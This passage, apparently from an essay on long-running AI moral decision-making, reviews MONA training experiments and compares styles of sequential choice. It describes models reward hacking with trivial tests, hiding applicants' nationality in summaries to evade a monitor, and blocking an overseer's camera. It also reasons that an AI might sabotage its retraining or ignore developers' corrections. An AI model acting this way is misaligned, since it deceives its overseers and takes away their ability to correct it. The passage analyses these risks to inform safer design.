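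Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered very little. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

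In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A model that didn't use nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The ordinary model scored more than that by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, which the monitor rarely detected. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

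In the third, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game after one box, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both. Using the original team's data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

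That agent had a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the overseer with one that had learned from examples, the best agent still didn't cheat, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient training, which is plausible because these runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original.

MONA also stops working if the overseer's approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy could infer the applicant's nationality. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either, and it rules out brilliant strategies whose value no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose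 risks they considered limited.

The most useful result for an AI that runs for years may be the theorem that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence its later situations or rewards, except where doing so earns approval now. Training therefore gives it no reason to prepare for conflict over its future, for instance by making itself hard to retrain. The theorem doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave, since the agent might pick up aims that its training doesn't encourage.

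MONA alone wouldn't stop the health service's bad pair of acts. It blocks schemes that an agent works out and an overseer doesn't understand, but no one planned closing the clinic and changing the ambulance order as a scheme. An overseer who approved any act with a 50% chance of being permissible would approve both. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of continuing with the best possible plan, the short-sighted agent follows a best plan. So an overseer who scored acts this way, at a constant exchange rate between the theories, would keep the agent from following dominated plans. The overseer would still have to choose a rule, as the agent would have had to without MONA.

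### What each style permits over the years

Small differences between the styles of choice add up. Suppose the AI faces something like Gustafsson's Case Two every year for twenty years, each time over a new moral question on which it starts out evenly divided. As before, leaving things alone is worth 4, acting on the latest argument is worth 3.4, and handing the decision to a board that will leave things alone is worth 3.8.

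| AI | Expected total, whichever theories are true |
|---|---|
| Myopic | 68 |
| Sophisticated, with a new handover each year | 76 |
| Sophisticated, with one permanent handover that costs 1 point | 79 |
| Resolute | 80 |

The third row is the worrying one because a permanent lock also shuts out strong arguments that the AI should act on. A sophisticated AI that expects to go wrong repeatedly still has a reason to prefer permanent locks, since one lock can require less sacrifice than twenty.

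Sophisticated choice doesn't distinguish between safe and dangerous ways for an AI to bind itself. When retraining is a coin toss, as in one version of Case Three, the AI would accept any loss smaller than one point on each theory to keep its retrained self from making the decisions. It could ask people to take over the decisions, or it could sabotage the retraining. If both options involve the same loss and work equally well, its moral theories rank them equally. Designers would have to rule out sabotage separately, for example by permitting only commitments that people can reverse.

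The table shows what each style permits if the designers add no such restrictions.

| Style | Acts | Binding itself | A new moral argument | Human correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Whatever passes the rule today | Sees no need | Acts on it at once | Doesn't prepare to resist it, if it considers only the present choice |
| Sophisticated | Whatever is best given its forecast of later choices | Will pay for it | May pay to avoid hearing it | May try to prevent it if the forecast is bad |
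| Resolute | The next step of its plan | Doesn't need it against its own changes of mind | Responds as the plan specifies | Responds as the plan specifies |

### A plan that allows for correction

The last column of the table raises the worry that a resolute AI, which keeps to its plan when its own judgement changes, might also keep to it when its developers change their minds. Farquhar and colleagues note that fixing a misbehaving system assumes that people can switch it off and replace it, which future systems might have incentives to resist. Resolve also doesn't protect an AI's plan against retraining, so a resolute AI could have the same motive for sabotage as a sophisticated one.

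The usual reply is that a plan can provide for correction, just as it can provide for new evidence. An AI whose plan includes "if the developers tell me to reopen the clinic, reopen it" follows its plan by obeying them.

That shows a resolute AI can accept correction, but not that it will. An AI that writes its own plan will include such a clause only where its moral theories favour doing so. In Case Three, the break-even point was a 62.5% chance that retraining favours the true theory, so an AI that thought the chance was lower would plan to ignore its developers.

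The designers therefore need to require the clause by letting the AI choose only among plans that comply with correction. Resolve then becomes an advantage, because a resolute AI would already have settled how to respond. A myopic or sophisticated AI that reconsiders everything at each step could meet a clever argument that this particular correction is a moral mistake, and act on it. But the resolute AI will also comply when the correction really is a mistake. If retraining is no better than a coin toss, compliance loses 1 point on each theory in Case Three. That loss seems worth accepting while nobody can check an AI's moral reasoning, though it might not be if people learned how to.

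### What developers' published rules say

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's document on how its models should behave. It says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Under this approach, the people in charge of a health service would be mainly responsible for its long-term plan, and the AI wouldn't apply its own moral rule for years at a time.

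OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports a new principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. This resembles the clause that designers would need to put in a resolute AI's plan. The article also reports a new principle on using memories of past conversations. Memory matters here because an AI that has forgotten it closed the clinic can't notice that the ambulance change would complete a bad pair.

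According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A model applying this to a chain of reasonable steps would catch the bad pair only if it added up the foreseeable consequences of both decisions, not just those of the ambulance change. Anthropic's idea of treating a reply as a policy doesn't settle this either, since it covers many people sending the same request, not a series of decisions.
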